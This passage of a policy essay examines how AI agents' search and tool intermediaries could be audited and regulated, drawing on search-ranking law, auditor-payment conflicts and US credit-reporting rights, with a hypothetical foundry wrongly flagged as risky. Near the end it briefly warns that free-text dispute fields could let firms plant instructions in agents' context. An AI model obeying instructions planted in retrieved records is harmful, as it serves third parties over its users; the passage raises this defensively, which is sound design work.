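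Auditors and operators can also disagree about when to publish findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. A delay protects users when the problem is a security flaw, but with a biased ranking, competitors would lose business for longer, and the operator could fix the program before anyone outside saw the problem. The auditor should therefore preserve the evidence before notifying the operator.

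### Who pays the auditor

Credit rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, show how payment can compromise a judgment. The large American agencies once sold their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began charging the companies that issue the bonds. An issuer could then hire the agency that offered the most favourable rating. In 2011 the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor models and a nationwide fall in house prices also contributed to the downgrades.

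Audits under the Digital Services Act have the same problem, since the platform chooses and pays its auditor. The Act tries to limit this conflict of interest. An audit firm can't have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous year, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But Accenture, its partner on embedded evaluation, also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, which gives it an interest in the industry's growth. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. The announcement also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding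 independent evaluation.

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. The two intend to run a fuller assessment in early 2027. Even an unpaid assessor may have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, because it needs permission to return. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its arrangement looks much like contract work.

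Other auditors may benefit from finding too many problems. A security firm can sell more protection if its scanner reports many threats, and a consultancy that advises publishers on AI search benefits if the ranking looks mysterious. Academics have an incentive to publish striking results. Committing to an analysis in advance, as Wang did, makes it harder to search the data for a striking result.

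Changing who chooses and pays the auditor can make audits more accurate. Esther Duflo and other economists tested this over two years with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. The auditors' reports became more accurate, and the factories reduced their pollution.

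A levy on large retrieval services and marketplaces could fund a similar scheme for intermediaries, with a regulator assigning the auditors. Checking the auditors' work might be easier than repeating measurements at a factory. The regulator could take a copy of a marketplace's ranking program, change it to favor certain tools, and see whether the auditor detects the change.

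## What the regulation of search ranking suggests

An auditor needs a rule to check an intermediary against, and search regulation offers more than twenty years of examples. Regulators have told search engines to label paid results, treat rivals' services like their own, share data with competitors and explain how they rank pages. They assumed that a person would read the results, so some of these rules suit agents better than others.

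### Labelling paid results

In 2002, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, advised search engines to distinguish paid results clearly from ordinary ones. The duty to do so comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices. In a letter updating the advice, Engle (2013) explained that people expect search engines to rank ordinary results by relevance. A hidden payment therefore misleads them even if every word of the result is true.

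Many search engines followed the advice at first, but the FTC later saw compliance decline, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Didit's *FTC gets serious about search engines paid/unpaid listings differentiation* (2013) reported survey findings that 62% of searchers didn't know that paid and unpaid results differed, and that only 18% could always tell them apart. The 2013 letter went to seven general search engines and 17 specialised ones, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. Under the letter, a service that reads results aloud should also announce which ones are ads.

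These letters are only guidance. To punish a search engine, the FTC would have to prove deception or reach a settlement. In 2020 it settled with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans. The FTC alleged that LendEDU called its rankings objective while selling places in them, and the company paid $350,000. A tool marketplace that secretly sold its top spot would face much the same legal risk.

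EU consumer law is stricter. Since 2022 its list of banned practices has included showing search results without clearly disclosing ads or payments for a higher rank. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the directive containing that list with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions. Both the existing law and the proposal cover dealings between businesses and consumers, so they would not protect the pump manufacturer when its agent picks a credit-check tool from a marketplace.

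### Favouring one's own services

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for promoting its own price-comparison service in search results and demoting rivals. On average, the highest-ranked rival appeared on page four, while the ten results on the first page received about 95% of clicks. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024.

Google had meanwhile let rival comparison services bid for places in its shopping box. But according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, ads that lead to a comparison service's own site fill an insignificant fraction of those places. A Stockholm court has since found that the abuse never stopped. Klarna Technologies brought that case for damages, and it cost Google £950 million.

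The EU's Digital Markets Act was meant to work faster. It sets standing rules for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the Commission designates. Article 6(5) bans them from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) found that Google had broken this rule for services including flights, hotels, maps, translation and games. PPC Land describes the Commission's test, which has three conditions:

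1. Google offers a service that is distinct from its search engine and appears among or beside the search results.
2. Other companies offer similar services that also appear there.
3. Google gives its own service more prominence, for example through a higher place, pictures or buttons.

The Commission doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. It also held that Google can't make rivals become its business partners to get equal prominence without justification for doing so. A tool marketplace that reserved its best places for tools running on its owner's servers would invite the same objection.

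The fine was €460 million, about 0.13% of the yearly turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The penalties for continued non-compliance are a stronger threat. They can reach 5% of average daily turnover, or about €49 million, for each day, so ten days at the maximum rate would exceed the fine.

In September, Google began redesigning its European search results. PYMNTS's *Google Overhauls European Search to Comply With EU Competition Rules* (2026) reports Google's warning that the changes could make search less useful and send less traffic directly to local businesses. The European Commission's decision doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, the features where Google's models write the answer. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to these features,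 and talks continue.

The marketplace that lists its owner's currency converter first would meet the three conditions. The converter is a separate product, a rival sells a similar one, and first place is more prominent. But the rule would bind the marketplace only if the Commission had designated its owner as a gatekeeper for that service.

### Explaining the ranking

The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation (2019/1150) takes a milder approach. Since 2020 it has required search engines and online marketplaces to describe the main factors in their rankings and the relative importance of those factors. They must also explain how payment can affect a business's rank. They need not publish their algorithms or any details that would help people manipulate the results.

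From such a description, Aldway could learn that authority and freshness matter, but not why a particular court notice ranked ninth. In its 2023 review, the Commission found that compliance was patchy and that there was little awareness of the Regulation among the businesses it protects. The Regulation also covers only marketplaces through which businesses reach consumers, so it excludes a marketplace that sells credit checks to companies.

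Even this duty may disappear. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the Regulation's repeal among the changes in a package meant to simplify digital law. *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, by Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands, supports removing overlaps with other laws but warns that full repeal would create loopholes. Göhsl's *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the repeal would also affect the ban on self-preferencing, because the Digital Markets Act borrows its definition of a search engine from the Regulation. EU member states agreed their position on the package only on 21 October 2026 (Rudl, *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*, 2026) and still have to negotiate it with Parliament, so the Regulation remains in force for now.

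The UK has gone further, though only for Google. In June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered the company to rank unpaid results by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria", including in its AI features. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) also obliges Google to explain its ranking and give notice of changes. Google must treat its own services as it treats competitors', with an exemption of up to six months for testing new features (CMA, *Fair ranking conduct requirement*, 2026). It has until 17 December 2026 to comply, so there are no results to judge yet.

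The UK order gives some website owners a remedy that the other rules lack. Under the CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice*, Google must offer a way to settle disputes with publishers whose sites it has manually excluded from its index. Aldway could use this process if Google manually excluded its website, but not to get the dismissal notice ranked higher, because the court publishes that notice and Google hasn't excluded it.

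### Making Google share its data

Labels and fair-ranking rules leave the dominant search engine in place. Courts and regulators have also tried to help rivals catch up by giving them some of the data that Google learns from.

In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he banned exclusive distribution contracts as a remedy, but refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He also ordered Google to share some data on how users interact with results and a one-time copy of part of its index data, and to sell search results to qualified competitors for a limited period. An AI company can qualify if it plans to compete in general search and meets security conditions.

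Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports. A group of states wants the court to ban payments for default placement altogether, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google argues that it succeeded by offering a better product and wants the monopoly finding overturned. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

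The EU's order is more detailed. Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires Google to offer other search engines anonymised data on rankings, queries, clicks and views. Google's first offer removed 90 to 100% of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, and hardly anyone took it up. In July 2026 the Commission specified what Google must share and with whom.

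AI chatbots that offer search now qualify to receive search data from Google. An applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly users of its search service in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if it is younger, have raised more than €50 million. It must pass an independent audit before receiving data, again within six months, and every year after that. It can use the data to improve how its chatbot finds pages, but not to train a general-purpose AI model or systematically copy Google's results. The price covers Google's cost of sharing the data plus a limited return, and access lasts up to five years.

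These conditions suit a company like OpenAI better than a search service that sells only to developers, which may struggle to show that it has 50,000 users of its own. The shared data would also help rivals less with searches about small firms than with searches about popular subjects, because Google must protect users' privacy by removing queries that contain rare terms, such as full names. "Aldway Castings" might well count as a rare term. If so, rivals could learn from Google's data which pages people prefer on mortgages or football, but not on Aldway.

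More good indexes would reduce the risk that five manufacturers' agents all miss the same court notice. But rivals that learn from Google's data could copy its mistakes, because people tend to click on whatever Google ranks first. The data includes each result's position, which lets a careful recipient correct for some of this bias.

Google must start sharing search data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google challenged the order in court in September 2026 and asked for it to be suspended. In a statement quoted in Schwartz's *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (2026), Google objects that it would have to hand over people's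 private search history "without sufficient anonymization". The Commission replies that Google would share no individual histories, and that each user would be in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language.

The UK has no comparable order. KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, told the CMA that the regulator's proposed duties for Google would do little to give competitors data or access to users.

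### How search order affects undecided voters

Part of the case for regulating search rankings rests on experiments with people. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections*, published by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson in 2015, reports the best known of these, five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India.

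In the American experiments, participants read short descriptions of two candidates in Australia's 2010 election and stated a preference. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on a mock search engine that gave every group the same 30 results in a different order. One group saw the pages favouring the first candidate at the top, another saw the reverse order, and a third saw a balanced order. Participants then stated their preference again.

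Epstein and Robertson measured the effect as the relative rise in support for whichever candidate the ranking favoured:

effect = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of supporters before the search and x′ the number after it. In the largest American experiment, with 2,100 participants, the effect was 37.1%. This is a percentage of the candidate's initial supporters, not of all voters. If 100 people in a group of 200 had supported the favoured candidate at first, a 37% rise would add 37 supporters, or 18.5% of the group.

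Most participants didn't notice the bias. Noticing was rarer when the researchers placed one page favouring the other candidate near the top.

The main criticism is that the setting made people easy to persuade. The American participants knew little about Australian politicians, had no other sources during the experiment and gave their answers straight afterwards. In an experiment with 2,150 voters during India's 2014 national election, the effect was only about 10%. The experiments measured what a biased ranking could do, and give no evidence that any search engine has tried to swing an election.

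In a 2017 follow-up, Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues tested remedies on 3,600 people. The effect was 39.0% without a warning, 22.1% with a warning that the ranking was biased, and 13.8% with a more detailed warning. Only alternating the two candidates' pages eliminated it. Wang's experiments with tool listings also suggest that changing the order works better than warning the agent.

The comparison with agents has limits. The voters chose what to open, so the findings are a better guide to agents that read a few pages than to agents that receive everything. Order usually affects the second kind less. The findings also average over many people, while thousands of agents running the same model may all share the same bias.

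### Whether a ranking can be neutral

A ban on biased ranking seems to require an unbiased ranking for comparison. American legal scholars have argued about this since the 2000s, under the name "search neutrality".

Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale argued for oversight of search engines in *Federal Search Commission?* (2008). They said competition can't correct hidden manipulation because users don't know which pages are missing. They also thought regulators could examine ranking methods in confidence, which would keep the methods secret from spammers.

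Eric Goldman had taken the opposite view in 2006. He argued that search engines have to make editorial choices, because otherwise spam would fill the results, and that users who dislike those choices can go elsewhere. In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010), James Grimmelmann found problems with each proposed definition of neutrality. Treating all websites equally would defeat the purpose of ranking. Protecting a site's existing traffic would stop a search engine from replacing that site with a better one. Measuring bias against the "correct" order would require someone to rank the sites first.

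Goldman's argument about switching is weaker for agents because the person who gets the answer, like the pump manufacturer's buyer, often doesn't know which search service supplied it and so can't switch to another. A deployer can switch more easily, but still needs evidence that something is wrong.

Grimmelmann's objection is harder to answer, but he later suggested an answer to part of it. In *Speech Engines* (2014) he compared a search engine to an adviser, who may give a mistaken opinion but shouldn't deceive the client about what that opinion is. An auditor could apply this standard to the log entry for Aldway without deciding where the dismissal notice belongs. If the service replaced the notice with a lower-scoring page because its publisher had paid, the service went against its own judgment. This check, like any that relies on the scores, fails if the scores are skewed.

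US free-speech law also limits the regulation of search ranking. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a federal court in Oklahoma treated Google's ratings of web pages as opinions and dismissed a claim by a company whose rating had fallen. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), a court in New York held that the First Amendment protected the Chinese search engine Baidu when its results left out writing that promoted democracy in China. In *e-ventures Worldwide v. Google* (2017), a court in Florida held that the First Amendment protected Google when it removed a firm's websites from its results.

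These are lower-court decisions about results for human readers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as expression, but left open how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behavior. It is also unsettled whether the same protection covers results that only a program reads. Labelling rules are easier to defend in court than ranking rules, because US courts more readily accept laws that make companies disclose plain facts about their products.

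### Paid placement in AI assistants

The companies that run the largest assistants differ on whether to show ads. Microsoft has shown them in Copilot since 2023, when the assistant was called Bing Chat. Google puts ads marked "Sponsored" in AI Overviews and AI Mode. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for users on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. It said the ads would be labeled, would appear below answers and would not influence what the model wrote. Anthropic announced in the same month that Claude would carry no ads or paid product placements.

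Payment can also affect shopping rankings when nobody has bought an ad. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on each sale. OpenAI described the product results as unsponsored, but when several merchants sold the same item, ChatGPT could consider whether each one supported the new checkout. A merchant that declined to join, and so paid no fee, could therefore rank lower.

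These labels and assurances are meant for the person using the assistant, but an agent that buys on someone's behalf needs the information as data. Some suppliers already provide it that way. SerpApi, which resold Google results to AI companies, returns ads and ordinary results in separate lists, so a developer can discard the ads before passing the results to the model. But the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol defined no field in which a tool's listing could disclose a payment. Wang knew of no registry that auctioned places, so a rule requiring such a field could be in place before any registry starts doing so.

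### Applying these rules to agents

A person reading a search page can see the label on a paid result directly. When an agent does the search, the label reaches the user only if the retrieval service includes it in its response, the host passes it to the model, any summary keeps it, and the agent mentions it in the answer. If each of these four steps preserves the label 80% of the time, the user learns of the payment in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of cases. Zhan and colleagues' memory experiments suggest that summaries are a likely weak point.

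The host can avoid most of these losses by handling the label in program code. It can remove paid results, move them to the end, or print "paid" beside a link regardless of what the model writes. A deployer could set this policy once for all its agents. This is an advantage over human search, where the FTC had to ask whether people would notice faint shading. Using code is also more dependable than leaving the decision to the model. Wang found that a "Sponsored" label changed some models' choices much more than others'. But the host can act only on payments that the service discloses, so enforcing the rule still requires inspections of contracts and logs.

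The self-preferencing rules are difficult to apply to assistants for a different reason. On Google's results page, investigators could see Google's hotel unit above its rivals' links. An assistant may recommend one hotel in a single sentence, leaving the user no list in which to find a rival, however persistent they are. To detect favouritism, a regulator would need the set of candidates the assistant chose from.

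One company can also own more of the chain. Google has an index, a browser, a phone operating system and the Gemini models. OpenAI is building an index for its own assistant, and Anthropic keeps a tool subregistry. Such a company can favour its own product at several stages, and its conduct at each stage may look reasonable. Its index might hold more pages about the product, its registry might describe it in more detail, and its model might have been trained on more text about it. An investigator who examined only the final ranking would miss the first two advantages, and perhaps all three.

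The definition of a separate service is a problem here too. The Commission could treat Google's hotel unit as distinct because it does things that a search engine doesn't, such as letting users filter offers by price. It also reasoned that a unit drawing on preselected suppliers doesn't meet the definition of a search engine, which in principle searches all websites. PPC Land expects that argument to apply to AI answers, since many draw partly on licensed content. But a company could reply that its assistant, index and checkout form a single product, so it has no separate service to favour.

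Some checks are easier for agents than for people. Few people run each search on two services, but an agent can do so cheaply. At DeepSeek's price of $0.75 per thousand calls, adding a second search to 10,000 supplier checks would cost $7.50, plus the cost of the model reading the results. The host can log both lists, count the pages that only one service returned, and send large disagreements to a person. This works only if the two services use different indexes, and none of the ranking rules described here requires a reseller to name the index behind its results.

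## What the regulation of credit bureaus suggests

The rules on search ranking protect people who search and businesses that compete for a place in the results, but they do little for a firm like Aldway Castings, whose problem is what a service tells other companies about it. Credit reporting law deals with that problem for individuals. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets people see and dispute the records that lenders, employers and insurers use to judge them. The Act has been in force long enough to show how well such rights work.

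### The person described is a stranger

A credit bureau gets its data from furnishers, mostly banks, card companies and debt collectors. It assembles the data into a file on each person and sells reports to lenders, who decide whether to lend and at what price. Furnishers and lenders deal with the bureau directly and can complain or leave if it serves them badly. The person in the file didn't choose the bureau and can't leave it. A bureau therefore has a strong commercial reason to avoid errors that cost lenders money, and a weaker one to avoid errors that only stop someone from getting a loan.

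Aldway's position is much like a borrower's. Publishers and data suppliers correspond to the furnishers, the retrieval service and the credit-check tool to the bureau, and the pump manufacturer to the lender. But a bank sends its data to a bureau deliberately and in a standard format, while a trade paper that reports a lawsuit may have no dealings with the service that retrieves its article.

Congress passed the Act largely because companies kept secret files on people. The complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a 2026 class action over AI hiring scores, quotes the congressional record. In 1969 the bill's sponsor, Senator William Proxmire, described a company whose files on 45 million people covered drinking, marital trouble and general reputation, much of it collected from neighbours. A later speech warned that computers could reduce a person to "impersonal 'blips'" and make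 them unemployable. A Senate report pointed out that people who don't know a report caused their rejection have no chance to tell their side.

### What the Act requires

The Act covers consumer reports. A consumer report is a bureau's communication about someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation or way of life, for use in decisions about consumer credit, insurance, employment and a few other matters. The FTC's *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2018) reproduces the text, which is in title 15 of the US Code. Six duties matter most here:

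- Permissible purpose (section 1681b): a bureau may supply a report only for listed purposes, such as credit, insurance, employment or a transaction that the person started. Customers must identify themselves and certify their purpose. Employers normally also need the person's written permission.
- Accuracy (section 1681e(b)): a bureau must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". A bureau with good procedures can issue a false report without breaking this rule.
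- Disclosure (section 1681g): on request, people can see what is in their file, the sources, and who obtained a report in the past year, or two years for employment.
- Disputes (section 1681i): a bureau must investigate a disputed item free of charge, normally within 30 days. It must correct or delete anything that is wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify.
- Adverse action (section 1681m): anyone who turns a person down because of a report must tell them, name the bureau, and explain their rights to a free copy and to dispute it.
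- Furnishers (section 1681s-2): a furnisher must not supply data it knows to be wrong, must correct its own errors, and must investigate disputes that a bureau passes on.

People who win a case for negligence can recover their actual losses. If the violation was wilful, they can instead get $100 to $1,000 without proving a loss, and possibly punitive damages. But the Act lets people sue a furnisher only for mishandling a dispute that came through a bureau, not for supplying false data in the first place. Someone who complains only to their bank may therefore be unable to sue it. In *Perry v. First National Bank* (2006), a federal appeals court held that individuals can't sue over a missing adverse-action notice either, so enforcement of that duty depends on regulators.

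### How accurate credit reports are

In 2012 the FTC reported on a study in which 1,001 volunteers checked their credit reports from the three national bureaus with expert help. According to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, 262 of them (26%) found a potentially important error and disputed it. Researchers then drew the reports again and counted an error as confirmed if the bureau had changed the report. One in five participants had an error corrected. About 5% had errors that could lead to worse terms on loans or insurance, according to Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports*.

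This way of counting can overstate or understate the number of errors. If a bureau deletes a true record because the bank didn't reply, that record is counted as an error, while a real error goes uncounted when a bureau wrongly rejects the dispute. In 2015 the FTC followed up with 121 participants who had unresolved disputes, and 84 still believed that at least one disputed item was wrong.

The size of the problem also depends on whether one counts people or reports. Slides presented to the Utah Legislature use the same study to describe 97.8% of reports as materially accurate, because only 2.2% had an error that could change the price of credit. Both figures are correct, since each person has three reports. If errors occurred independently in the three reports, a rate of 2.2% per report would affect 1 − 0.978³, or 6.5%, of people. The observed share is lower, presumably because some people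 have errors in more than one report. A retrieval service could similarly return accurate results 98% of the time and still misdescribe much more than 2% of the firms that agents look up.

### From a letter to a code

A 2006 report by the Federal Reserve and the FTC describes the dispute process. The person writes to the bureau, the bureau forwards the dispute to the furnisher, the furnisher investigates and replies, and the bureau reviews the reply and informs the person. Most disputes go through an automated system called e-OSCAR, in which the bureau turns the complaint into a two- or three-digit code, such as one for "not his/hers".

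Consumer advocates have long criticised this system. A code leaves out details needed to investigate the dispute, and a furnisher can respond by just checking that the bureau's record matches its own. That check won't catch a mistake the furnisher made, because both records will contain it. Since 2013 the system has been able to send furnishers the documents people submit, but these help only if the furnisher reads them.

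Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a woman whose card issuer had credited late fees and interest back to her account. She alleged that her credit reports still showed a growing balance. She disputed this with three bureaus, but they kept the debt on file. The court refused to dismiss her claim that the bureaus had failed to investigate reasonably.

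A language model could now read the whole letter and compare it with the evidence, so an intermediary would not have to use codes as the bureaus do. The intermediary would still need an answer from someone with access to the original facts.

### Complaints and enforcement

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees the credit bureaus, received about 6,635,400 complaints in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). That was more than double the previous year's total, and about 5.8 million of the complaints concerned credit or consumer reporting (Orrick, *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025*, 2026).

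These numbers are a poor measure of how many reports are wrong. The CFPB attributes part of the growth to AI tools that act for individuals and to businesses that try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*. In response, the agency has required people since February 2026 to accept a series of statements about their eligibility before submitting a complaint (National Consumer Law Center, *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People*). The center, an advocacy group, sees this as an attempt to discourage real complaints.

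Federal enforcement has also shrunk. In February 2025 the CFPB's new acting director, Russell Vought, ordered the agency to stop nearly all its work, ProPublica reports. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) counted only four public enforcement actions on credit reporting and related services in 2025, and six cases that the CFPB dismissed. A later plan would eliminate 80% of the agency's enforcement staff and 85% of its supervision posts, according to NCLC's *Trump Administration Concocts New Plan to Disable CFPB*. Some cases have survived, including a suit against one credit bureau that a court allowed to proceed in October 2025 (Orrick's *District court allows CFPB’s amended FCRA claims to proceed* (2025)).

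As the CFPB withdrew, TransUnion and Experian gave relief to a smaller share of the people who complained about them. Equifax mostly maintained its rate. It was under an order the CFPB had issued in January 2025, along with a $15 million fine, for failures such as ignoring people's documents and letting deleted errors return. The comparison covers only three companies, which may differ in other ways, but it suggests that a right to correction depends heavily on whether anyone is supervising.

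Private lawsuits continue. Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to people whose scores it had misreported to lenders because of a three-week coding error in 2022 (Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*). No furnisher had sent bad data, and people would have had trouble spotting the error because their files could be correct while their scores were wrong. The same could happen to a firm whose pages are all accurate if a faulty update changes its ranking.

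### Who can sue over a false record

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court limited who can sue in federal court over a false record. When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in 2011, the dealer's credit report on him carried an alert that his name matched one on a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, and had made the same mistake with thousands of other people.

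The class had 8,185 members. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential lenders during the seven months for which the parties had data, and the Court let those people sue over TransUnion's careless procedures. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but the Court held, by five votes to four, that a false record caused them no concrete harm if nobody had sent it to a third party. They argued that TransUnion had probably sent out many of their reports at other times, but the Court found the evidence too weak.

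If similar rules applied to agents, a firm would have no federal claim over an error in an index or a memory store unless it could prove that an agent had received the record. Usually only the intermediary's or the deployer's logs could show this, so a service that kept no logs would be harder to sue. A law that creates correction rights would therefore also need to require logs.

### A false insolvency record about a supplier

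In the foundry case, the credit-check tool rated Aldway Castings "elevated risk" and gave no reasons. Suppose the rating came from an insolvency notice about Aldway Coatings, an unrelated company. The Fair Credit Reporting Act would not help Aldway Castings, because it defines a consumer as an individual.

In 1976 the business credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet told five subscribers that Greenmoss Builders, a Vermont construction company, had filed for bankruptcy. In fact a former Greenmoss worker had filed, and a 17-year-old employee of the bureau had confused the two. Greenmoss found out only because its bank mentioned the report. Dun & Bradstreet sent the subscribers a correction but refused to tell Greenmoss who they were. Greenmoss sued for defamation, and in 1985 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $350,000. Few small suppliers could afford nine years of litigation, and most would not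 hear about the report from their bank.

Under a law for suppliers modelled on the 1970 Act, the manufacturer would tell Aldway that a report had contributed to its rejection, and name the tool's provider. Aldway would ask the provider for its file, find the notice about Aldway Coatings, and dispute it. The provider would send the dispute to the company that supplied its insolvency data, compare the two firms' registration numbers, and remove the notice within 30 days. If Aldway asked, the provider would then tell its other customers about the removal.

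| Duty in the Act | Counterpart for an agent's intermediary | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible purpose | Customers declare why they want a file on a named firm or person | Ordinary search queries carry no stated purpose, and most pages are public |
| Maximum possible accuracy | The service matches records by registration number, and checks for later rulings | The service doesn't write the pages and can't verify most of them |
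| Disclosure to the person | A firm can see its records, their sources and who received them | A search service assembles results for each query and may hold no file |
| Investigation of disputes | The service checks with the source, then corrects, removes or flags the item | Sources on the open web may not reply, and many disputes may be false |
| Notice of adverse action | The deployer tells a rejected supplier which service it relied on | The deployer may not know which item changed the agent's decision |
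| Furnishers' duties | Data suppliers correct their errors and pass on the corrections | Publishers may have no relationship with the service |
| Notice to past recipients | The service sends corrections to every host that received the record | Copies and summaries may have lost their link to the record |

Adverse-action notice may be the hardest of these to apply. A lender rejects an identifiable applicant, but a purchasing agent might look at forty foundries and shortlist three. Sending 37 notices would be easy, but most recipients would learn only that they ranked lower on a list. A narrower rule could require a notice when an agent eliminates a supplier because of a specific negative record. The deployer would then need a reliable way to detect those cases. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence. It would be better to rerun the decision without the record and compare the results.

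### How a correction reaches other agents

Under the 1970 Act, a bureau can't return a deleted item to a person's file unless the furnisher certifies that the item is complete and accurate, and the bureau must tell the person if it does return the item. A retrieval service would need a similar block, because its crawler could collect the false notice again the next day. The Act also requires the three national bureaus to run a system that lets a furnisher report a correction to all of them.

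A company that resells a credit bureau's reports has five business days to decide whether it caused a disputed error. If it didn't, it must pass the dispute to the bureau that supplied the information. A similar rule would suit AI search, which also relies on resellers. Aldway could complain to the one company it knows about, and each company would have to pass the complaint to its own supplier.

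The rule on past recipients has a gap. For reports unrelated to employment, people can find out who received one in the past year, but the bureau must notify only those who received it in the past six months. If agents screened Aldway 20 times a year at regular intervals, Aldway could identify about 20 recipients and have the provider notify about ten, but would have to contact the others itself.

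A lender that receives a correction has no duty under this rule to reconsider its decision. In 1970 the lender's copy of the report might have been a sheet of paper in a closed file, but an agent's copy can stay in its memory and influence its next decision about the same supplier. A rule for agents would therefore have to oblige recipients to act. The host would search the agent's memory for the withdrawn record and anything derived from it, including the note that the agent once rejected Aldway. This is feasible if each memory has a provenance record. Otherwise, the host would largely be guessing which memories came from the withdrawn record.

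The provider could also publish a list of withdrawn record numbers, as certificate authorities do for revoked certificates. Hosts would check the list before using a stored record. The provider would not have to contact each customer or reveal its customers' names to Aldway. Dun & Bradstreet and Greenmoss disagreed over whether to reveal customers' names.

Other agents may read the false record while the provider investigates. At 20 screenings a year, Aldway could expect 1.6 more during the 30 days. The Act lets a person add a statement of up to 100 words to the file, but only after an investigation fails to resolve the dispute. Agents could benefit from an earlier warning. An agent can read every such statement, whereas a human lender who relies on a score may never read one. The warning should be a standard field with a value such as "disputed", since free text would let any firm put praise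 or instructions into the context of its customers' agents.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Credit reporting rules fit best when a record concerns an identifiable person or firm, makes a claim that someone can check, and comes from a known source. An insolvency notice meets all three conditions. The rules can also address some omissions, because the Act lets people dispute the completeness of a file as well as its accuracy. Several federal courts have held that a report can be inaccurate if it is literally true but misleading. A file that mentioned the lawsuit over Aldway's cracked housings but not its dismissal could well be misleading in this way.

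The rules fit a ranked list of web pages less well. The trade-press report about the lawsuit was accurate when the paper published it, and the dismissal notice was in the index. Aldway objects that the report ranked first and the notice ninth. Correcting either page would not help, and the Act has no procedure for disputing a rank. A service could instead link the two pages so that it returns the notice whenever it returns the report.

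The comparison fails almost completely for general claims. When an intermediary gives agents a one-sided selection of material on remote work, the material describes nobody in particular, so nobody has a special right to demand a correction. If anyone could dispute such material, the service would have to rule on every public controversy. The comparison also fits tool choice poorly. A tool provider could reasonably dispute a false statement that its product doesn't work in Germany, but its place in a list is a matter for the ranking rules, and a rival's exaggerated listing is a matter for advertising law.

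People can also use correction rights to suppress true reports. *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (WTOP, 2026) quotes the CFPB describing its complaint system as "overwhelmed by fictitious claims". Web search has had the same problem with copyright complaints. In 2023 Google sued people it accused of using thousands of false copyright notices to remove competitors' pages from its results.

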